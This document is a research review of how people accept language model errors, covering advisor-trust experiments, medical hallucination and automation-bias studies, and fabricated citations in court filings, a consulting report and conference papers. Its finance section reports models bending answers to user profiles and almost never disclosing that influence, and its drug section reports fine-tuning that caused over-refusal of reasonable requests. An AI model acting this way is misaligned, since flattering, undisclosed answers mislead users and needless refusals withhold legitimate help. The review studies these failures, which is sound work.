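Experience with an advisor made a large difference to whether students believed it, but only if they learned the right answers. Among the others, 48% believed an advisor that had misled them four times in a row and 38% believed an accurate one, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students also accepted the misleading advisor's last answer as often as the accurate one's, although in the exit survey they rated the misleading advisor as wrong more often.

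Feedback also had a drawback, because students who saw that the advisor had been right four times became more willing to accept its one false answer. Trusting an advisor with a perfect record is sensible, but it means that accurate feedback about a good tool can make people more likely to accept its rare errors.

These rates are probably higher than for ordinary hallucinations, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. The one-line hints were much less convincing. When students got feedback, they accepted the final false hint 25% of the time after four correct hints and 6% of the time after four false ones. The pattern matters more than the exact rates, because most chatbot users rarely find out which answers were wrong.

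### Warnings and training

The students had also read that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. All of them saw this warning, so its effect is unknown, but they still accepted a lot of wrong advice. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they review. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

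More specific warnings look more promising. In work that the review cites, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail became better at detecting its errors on three tasks. This makes sense, because a specific warning helps readers decide which answers to doubt, whereas a general one applies equally to all of them. The evidence is still limited, and none of the reviewed studies tested whether people check some kinds of content, such as prices or opening hours, more than others.

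The evidence for AI literacy training is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations rely mostly on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what people do afterwards. They instead analysed more than 17,000 messages to and from 214 chatbots that 87 educators had built during a course, and found that the educators' tests of their own chatbots didn't match how other people then used them. This is better evidence than a quiz, but it doesn't measure whether trained people accept fewer wrong answers.

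### Whether people check less as models improve

Better models may leave readers less alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking can rise as accuracy improves, because human inspectors are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. It also cites a theoretical result that employers must pay more to keep supervisors vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. Neither point comes from experiments with chatbot users. In the feedback groups of the study by Jones and colleagues, students accepted the final false answer about three times as often from an advisor that had always been right as from one that had always been wrong. This offers some support, but the gap in accuracy between those advisors was far larger than between two generations of a chatbot.

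Checking less can also be rational. Suppose acting on an error costs $1,000, and a check takes $10 worth of time and catches 80% of errors. On average, a check then saves $800 times the error rate, so it is worth doing only when more than 1.25% of answers are wrong.

| Error rate | Reader checks? | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | $10 | $10 | $20 |
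| 5% | No | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| 1% | Yes | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| 1% | No | $0 | $10 | $10 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, a sensible reader stops checking. The expected loss from errors stays at $10, so the better model's only benefit is the time saved on checking. Total losses could rise if the reader then used the tool for more tasks.

Readers may stop checking answers before the model is accurate enough to justify it. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 5% will skip the check and lose an average of $50 per answer instead of $20. Avoiding this mistake requires a good estimate of the tool's accuracy, and without feedback most people in these experiments estimated it poorly.

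## What errors cost in medical and other decision support

A language model's errors can do more damage when people use it to help diagnose illness, choose treatments or analyse companies than when it invents a scene in a film. Tests of models alone measure how often a request leads to an error in this kind of work, and experiments with people measure how often an error changes a decision. Finding out whether anyone was harmed requires records from practice.

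### Invented details in patient cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease (*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*). The inventions included "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). The researchers counted any elaboration on the invented detail as a hallucination. One model described the fictitious Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhoea.

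On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail 66% of the time. A cautionary prompt lowered this to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's announcement, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes the prompt as a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. The average fell by a third, although the announcement reports that the warning cut errors "nearly in half".

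Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. Each case came in a short and a long version with the same medical content, and the short versions had slightly higher odds of hallucination. A longer case may give the model more to discuss besides the invented detail.

These rates apply only to cases that contain a false detail. If one in 100 real requests had one, GPT-4o without the caution would elaborate on a false detail about five times in 1,000 requests. The experiment also can't show whether the caution makes models flag real but unusual tests as doubtful, because every case contained a false detail. Such false alarms would be a serious drawback in medicine, where many real diseases have unfamiliar names.

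Newer models may not do better. GPT-5 had a rate of 65% in a 2026 follow-up with the same method, according to a second-hand report from the software vendor Respan. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarizes another 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, in which models were usually less likely to accept false medical claims presented with a fallacious argument. Appeals to authority made models more likely to accept them, which fits the earlier finding that models deferred more to a suggestion from an attending physician.

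### Hallucinations that could change treatment

Many hallucinations in medical answers would not affect the patient. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained an invented element, such as a nonexistent bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a treatment decision. The most common problem by far was a citation the researchers couldn't verify.

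The five models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically consequential errors only from 10% to 16%. A hospital that used the overall rate to choose between them would mostly be comparing the quality of their citations.

The 13% figure depends heavily on how Allaf and Ozcan defined severity. They counted an invented treatment protocol as clinically consequential but an invented appliance as only a waste of time or money. Their rules also largely limited clinically consequential errors to the 225 answers to questions that contained an invented element. If all 65 came from those answers, the rate among them would be 29%. The questions were a stress test, so neither figure is an estimate of how often orthodontists would get dangerous advice.

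### Drug requests that make no sense

A patient who doesn't know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug might ask a chatbot why one is safer than the other. Any answer that gives a reason would be false. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested requests of this kind for 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. The team's earlier work had found that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors.

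GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B went along with 47, while Llama 3 70B refused 21. The researchers then told the models that they could refuse, and also prompted them to recall the facts about the drugs:

| Model | Refused, original request | Refused, with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
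| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

In their 47 refusals, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 8B refused more often with the additions but usually did not give the right reason, so a patient would still not learn that the drugs were identical.

Permission to refuse is easy to add to any medical chatbot, and on its own it led GPT-4 and GPT-4o to refuse more than 60% of the requests. The reminder is less practical, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall, and a patient asking the question would not know it.

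Training on 300 examples had a larger effect. GPT-4o mini went from refusing 12 of 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training examples, to refusing all 100. After training, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of 20 reasonable requests and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20, so the training seems to have caused over-refusal, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it did not. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing a quarter of reasonable questions would make a medical chatbot much less useful.

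### Missing advice in mental-health answers

An answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) generated 2,075 mental-health questions that varied in the user's background, the topic, the context and the emotional tone, and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B. Three people marked each answer for hallucinations and for omissions of clinically important advice.

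Hallucinations occurred in 6.5% of answers and omissions in 13.2%, with large differences between topics:

| Topic | Questions | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Living with depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

Answers to crisis questions contained hallucinations less often than average, but more than a third of them left out something important. This is partly because the marking standard required safety guidance, such as crisis resources, even when the user hadn't asked for it. That standard is reasonable, since someone in a crisis may not think to ask. A missing telephone number is also harder for a reader to notice than a false statement, because there is no claim to question.

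According to the paper's abstract, context and tone were most consistently associated with failure, but the evidence for context is stronger. When the researchers paired failures with successes that were similar in background, topic and tone, the failures had longer and harder context. The context averaged 21.6 words in omissions and 12.9 in their paired successes, and 21.9 words in hallucinations and 17.1 in theirs. Tone helped a statistical model predict failures, but when the researchers matched pairs on the other features and let tone vary, failures and successes did not differ significantly in tone.

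Tone may still be harmful. The same method also found no significant effect of topic, despite the high omission rate for crisis questions, so it may have missed real effects or attributed them to context. The result is also weak evidence that the user's background doesn't matter, because each characteristic appeared in very few questions. Only about 40 questions (1.9%) identified the user as a woman.

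### User preferences in financial analysis

Financial software often gives a model information about the person using it. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested whether this information leads models to wrong answers. The researchers work at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, they compared users who objected to an answer with user profiles that favoured a wrong one:

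| Model | Accuracy, question alone | User says the answer is wrong | User proposes a wrong answer | Profile favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

The profiles reduced accuracy much more than open disagreement did. GPT-5.2 withstood both kinds of objection but lost 38 points when the profile favoured a wrong answer. Direct contradiction swayed Claude Sonnet 4.5 unusually easily, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 45%. With neutral profiles, such as a stated preference for brief answers, all the models stayed between 80% and 85%, so personal information alone doesn't reduce accuracy.

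Some of these errors are debatable. One profile said that the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. An analyst might want the model to use that formula, even though the answer key uses a different one. Errors are harder to defend with another profile, which described an analyst who had reported AI assistants for calculating a growth rate above 18% and who could approve or reject AI tools for the whole team.

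In either case, the model should say that the profile affected its answer, but it usually didn't. In a second test, models had to find the financial information themselves and received the profile in the result of a tool call. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models acknowledged the profile's influence in at most 2% of answers and didn't mention it in 95% to 100% of their wrong answers. An analyst would see a growth rate that matched their expectations, with no sign that those expectations had influenced it.

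Using another model to remove biased information beforehand raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on FinanceBench from 49% to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 24% to 61%. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether analysts noticed the errors or estimate how much money the errors would have cost.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model that gives good medical answers in a test may still not help a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to each judge up to two of ten medical scenarios as though they were the patient. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of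 the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell in two steps:

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

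On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never named a relevant condition in the conversation. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the drop in performance in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say. The models made mistakes too, such as focusing on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

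The larger loss came after the model had answered, when participants had to judge which of its suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The controls, who used ordinary sources, were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, which puts their success rate at no more than about 48%. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Participants overall chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone.

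Dangerous exceptions may not show up in an average. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, a medical emergency. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that such a small difference in wording would change the advice.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a scenario showed no relationship to how hard real people found it. This is a reason for caution about other studies that use simulated users, including the tests in which details arrive over several messages. The three models date from 2024, so current ones might ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show that they do.

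### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

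| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in leading diagnoses came from the other three. Accuracy with flawed advice would then have been about 62%, or 29 points lower than with sound advice. The physicians could check the advice against their ordinary resources.

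The trial compared flawed advice with perfect advice, so it can't show whether physicians would do better without the model. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* did compare physicians with and without a language model. Fifty attending physicians and residents scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Evidently, physicians can accept bad advice and also fail to benefit from good advice, so like other readers they don't distinguish well between the two.

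Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated rather than produced by a language model, but people come to rely on a chatbot in a similar way when it is usually right.

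Warnings about particular cases may help physicians who use a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

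Evidence from public services is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to US food assistance, cites a randomized trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. A family could lose its benefits because of a wrong answer about eligibility, but an accuracy score wouldn't show whether the family appealed or a supervisor corrected the decision.

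### One invented procedure

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* provides measured rates for two of the three factors in the expected-loss formula. Researchers checked 50 discharge notes drafted by a model. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that staff hadn't applied. Six physicians each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false statement.

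The chance of a fabrication was therefore 1 in 50, and the chance that it survived editing was 1 in 6. Nobody measured the loss, so suppose that an invented procedure in a finished note costs $3,000 on average, for example through a missed treatment or a wrong bill:

0.02 × 0.167 × $3,000 = $10 per note.

This amounts to one false procedure in every 300 finished notes, but the estimate is very rough because each rate is based on a single event. The true fabrication rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%, and the chance that a fabrication survives review could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%.

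Larger studies of other systems provide limited further evidence. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one in eight remained after review, which is close to one in six. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of almost 13,000 sentences in which 44% of the hallucinations in model-written notes could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If the same share applied to the discharge notes, about one finished note in 700 would contain a hallucination that could affect care.

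The model's drafts also contained six omissions, but physicians writing by hand had left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. The harm from using the model depends on how its drafts compare with the notes physicians would otherwise have written, so counting every omission would overstate it.

### From wrong answers to injuries

Scores on written cases don't measure injury to patients. A written case ends when the participant gives an answer, whereas a real patient may have more tests, see another doctor or return when the symptoms get worse, and a pharmacist may stop a dangerous prescription. Practice can also be more dangerous than an experiment, because patients are frightened and physicians are busy. Researchers choose how many errors to include, so a trial with wrong advice in half its cases is little evidence of how often a physician would encounter such advice at work.

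Similar errors have affected real treatment, although the evidence comes from older software that reads electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

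If the 10% refers to all the wrong readings, about 40% of the errors that clinicians accepted led to unnecessary treatment. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding, but these figures are for treatments, and some patients may not have been harmed. The rates also can't be applied to language models, which produce different errors and explain them in fluent prose. To estimate injuries from a chatbot, a hospital would need to record which advice was wrong, whether a clinician followed it, and what happened to the patient.

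## What errors cost in legal, consulting and academic writing

Courts often keep a fuller record of language model errors than hospitals, which seldom record which wrong answer a clinician followed. When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, a judge can demand an explanation under oath, which sometimes includes what the lawyer asked a chatbot and why nobody checked the reply. Similar errors have appeared in consulting and academic writing, but there is far less evidence about how they happened.

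### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is the sanctions order that P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, issued in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca answered that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the deadline.

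Schwartz's firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for work. His first message told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT agreed that it was, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for them, in messages that included:

- "provide case law in support that statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy"
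- "show me specific holdings in federal cases"
- "show me more cases"

ChatGPT supplied cases with judges and quotations, and six of those that Schwartz cited were fake. Avianca's lawyers argued that he had cited no existing authority for his argument, so his requests for supporting cases probably rested on a false premise. In the messages Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether courts had ruled the other way. A single conversation can't show that a neutral question would have prevented the fabrications, and a chatbot from early 2023 might have invented cases anyway.

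Schwartz's expectations help explain his response when Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces his sworn statement that he thought ChatGPT worked "like a highly sophisticated search engine". A search engine can return an irrelevant case but doesn't invent one. Schwartz assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. He had also looked for the leading case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it.

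Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. The order doesn't establish that he asked before filing, though the story is often told that way. In his May *Affidavit* (2023), Schwartz stated that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that the assurance had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after Castel ordered an explanation, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith.

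No matter when Schwartz asked, the reply was a very weak check because it came from the system that had produced the case. An independent check required entering the citation in a legal database, which Schwartz knew he could do on free websites.

When the court demanded copies of the cases, Schwartz got excerpts from ChatGPT and had them filed. Even reading them would have helped. The *Varghese* excerpt begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Another fake decision cites itself as precedent.

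A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, could have caught the errors. He signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. When Avianca challenged the citations in its reply, LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. Even the lawyers' brief on the sanctions listed three of the fake opinions among its authorities until their counsel noticed and corrected it.

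### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited list of hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 1,455 on May 17.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough, although he includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Not every entry involves a punishment, because some courts only issue a warning.

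Lawyers are a minority of the people in the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026:

| US entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction recorded | 116 |
| Lawyers, with a fine or fee award recorded | 158 |

The pattern is similar in Britain. In October 2026, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classified 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't show who makes more errors. Nobody has counted how many filings each group wrote with AI, which we would need to know to compare them.

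The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline will probably disappear as he keeps finding decisions from recent quarters. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but it held only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. Part of the 19% fall between the first and third quarters may be real, but it is too early to say how much.

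A change in how often errors are detected could also hide a change in how often they occur, or be mistaken for one. Suppose 1,000 filings in one quarter contain a fabrication and opponents catch 40% of them, producing 400 cases. If the number of such filings falls to 800 and opponents catch 50%, there are still 400 cases. The database would show the same count for both quarters because it records only errors that someone discovered and a court then discussed.

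In most legal cases involving hallucinations, we can't tell whether the user asked an open question, demanded support for a conclusion or only asked the model to improve some prose. Of Vaquill's 587 entries for US lawyers, 466 (79%) don't identify the tool, let alone the prompt. Where a tool is named, ChatGPT is the most common, but about 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. *Mata* is unusual because the court obtained the chat history.

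### Five lawyers and no check

In one of the better-documented recent cases, the patent dispute *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had signed a brief with fabricated and misdescribed authorities. Lexos's expert witness had used an incomplete definition of a term in the patents, and Overstock wanted the court to exclude the expert's testimony. Lexos's lawyers had to argue that exclusion was too harsh.

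The lawyer who drafted the brief used ChatGPT twice. The second time, he told it to take the role of a judge and "write an order that denies the motion to strike with caselaw support", which he believed was the best way to find a closely matching case. He set the conclusion in advance and asked for authorities to support it, much as Sathyanathan and colleagues did when they tested requests for a report confirming a false claim.

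ChatGPT's results looked better than real research would have. It invented a quotation from *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, a real decision, to the effect that a court shouldn't exclude an expert simply for using a wrong definition. The appeals court in that case upheld the exclusion of expert testimony for exactly that reason. ChatGPT also invented a Kansas case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which the drafter cited twice.

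Each of the five lawyers had a reason for not checking:

| Lawyer | Contact with the brief | Reason for not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter, from a separate firm | Wrote it | Meant to, but was caring for two dying relatives |
| Lead attorney | Never looked at it | Left it to the drafter |
| Senior counsel | Never reviewed it | Was working on another motion, then abroad on vacation |
| Associate | Made small edits and added exhibit numbers | Wasn't expected to question a lawyer with 30 years' experience |
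| Local counsel | Read it on the day it was due | Saw nothing suspicious and relied on the drafter and the associate |

Four of the five lawyers who signed relied, directly or indirectly, on the drafter to check the authorities, and the drafter didn't. If each lawyer had independently had a 50% chance of noticing the fake authorities, all five would have missed them only about 3% of the time.

Local counsel read the brief for anything odd, but no quotation or citation drew his attention, although he had found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief. A model's invented citations are usually complete, so they don't look odd to a proofreader.

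The lead attorney's firm banned using AI to write court documents. The ban didn't cover the drafter, who worked elsewhere, and the court noted that a ban offers little protection without training, enforcement or verification. The court fined the drafter $5,000, revoked his permission to appear in the case and told him to report himself to the state authorities that license him. It fined the lead attorney and the senior counsel $3,000 each and also fined local counsel, but imposed no further sanction on the associate.

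A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

### Real cases, false descriptions

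A simple citation search does not catch a false description of a real case, so the checker has to open the decision and compare it with the claim.

A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows how such an error can outlast a correction. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on January 22, 2026, and five days later the defendants identified fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in it. The plaintiffs submitted a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the correction removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* contains no such idea and concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

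According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used the tool to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training. Brinsa reports that Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of its safeguards.

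Unlike Schwartz, who asked for cases, this lawyer at least partly wanted tighter prose. Asking a model to condense an argument may also introduce errors, even though it sounds safer than asking for authorities. Luo and colleagues found that models add claims when they edit a doctor's reply for tone, and a legal sentence can change meaning when it gets shorter. Will asked who had entered the prompts and how the output reached the brief, but there is no published chat history like the one in *Mata*, so we can't tell whether the false descriptions came from the editing or from a search.

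Vaquill describes a similar problem to the one in Delaware in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported, and the judge called it a coverup.

Tools built for lawyers reduce this risk by searching a database of real decisions before answering, but they can still retrieve an irrelevant decision or misread one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites the best-known test of such tools, by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates include answers that describe real cases falsely.

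Some of their questions had false premises, and access to the right documents doesn't help much if the model accepts them. One question asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage throughout the US. Ginsburg had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, accepted the premise and added more false information about the case.

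These rates show that a lawyer who switches from a general chatbot to a legal product still needs to check the answers. They are not estimates for today's tools in ordinary use, because the researchers tested the products in 2024 and chose many questions to be difficult. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision that Vaquill discusses, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product. The appeals court noted that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

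### A consulting report

In court, opposing lawyers have the motive and skill to check every citation, and they found the errors in *Mata*, the Kansas patent case and the Delaware fee dispute. Clients usually hire consultants to do research for them, so errors in consulting reports may go unnoticed for longer.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on the country's automated system for penalizing welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a nonexistent book on a subject outside her field. The report also cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and in October 2025 it agreed to refund the final instalment of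 its fee.

Deloitte didn't publish the prompts or say that the model had caused the errors, so we don't know whether anyone asked for a certain number of sources, as in the example of the consultant with six documents, or asked the model to find support for text that staff had already written. Deloitte and the department either didn't check the reference list against a library catalogue before publication or missed several books and papers that the catalogue didn't list.

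The department said that the corrections didn't change the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, since a report can contain a fabricated reference and still reach a sound conclusion. But readers who trusted the references would have thought the conclusions were better supported than they were. The refund was an amount that Deloitte and its client agreed on, not a measure of the value of the lost evidence.

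### References in accepted papers

Researchers can measure how often academic papers contain fabricated references, unlike court cases, because they can check every accepted paper. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It confirmed 100 fabricated references in 51 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned.

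This is much lower than the rates at which models invent references in tests, some of which exceed 50%, but the figures aren't comparable. Many authors don't use a model to write their references, and others remove the fakes before submitting. A paper also typically has dozens of references, nearly all of them real, so GPTZero confirmed far less than 1% of all references as fabricated. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the scan could have missed references that look like real papers with a few wrong details.

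Machine learning specialists had peer-reviewed and accepted all 51 papers, though they presumably know that models fabricate references. Reviewers mostly judge a paper's method and results and may assume that the authors have read what they cite, so, like the co-signing lawyers in Kansas, they can end up relying on a check that the authors never made.

A fake reference in a paper mainly wastes the time of readers who search for it and casts doubt on the rest of the work, though it doesn't make the paper's experiments wrong. It can also spread if later authors copy it into their own bibliographies without looking it up.

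### Who pays

Fines are the easiest cost to count, but other people often pay more than the person who used the model:

| Cost | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Lawyer or firm | $5,000 in *Mata* |
| Finding the errors | Opponent, unless the court orders repayment | Costs of up to $10,000 in a Massachusetts insurance case |
| Weaker argument or loss of a lawyer | Client | Lexos's corrected brief kept only three of its case citations |
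| Discipline | Lawyer | Six-month suspension from one court in *Lnu v. Blanche* |
| Investigating and ruling on the errors | Court | A 34-page order in *Mata* and a 36-page one in Kansas |
| Reputation | Lawyer, and judges falsely named as authors | Publicity and letters to the judges in *Mata* |

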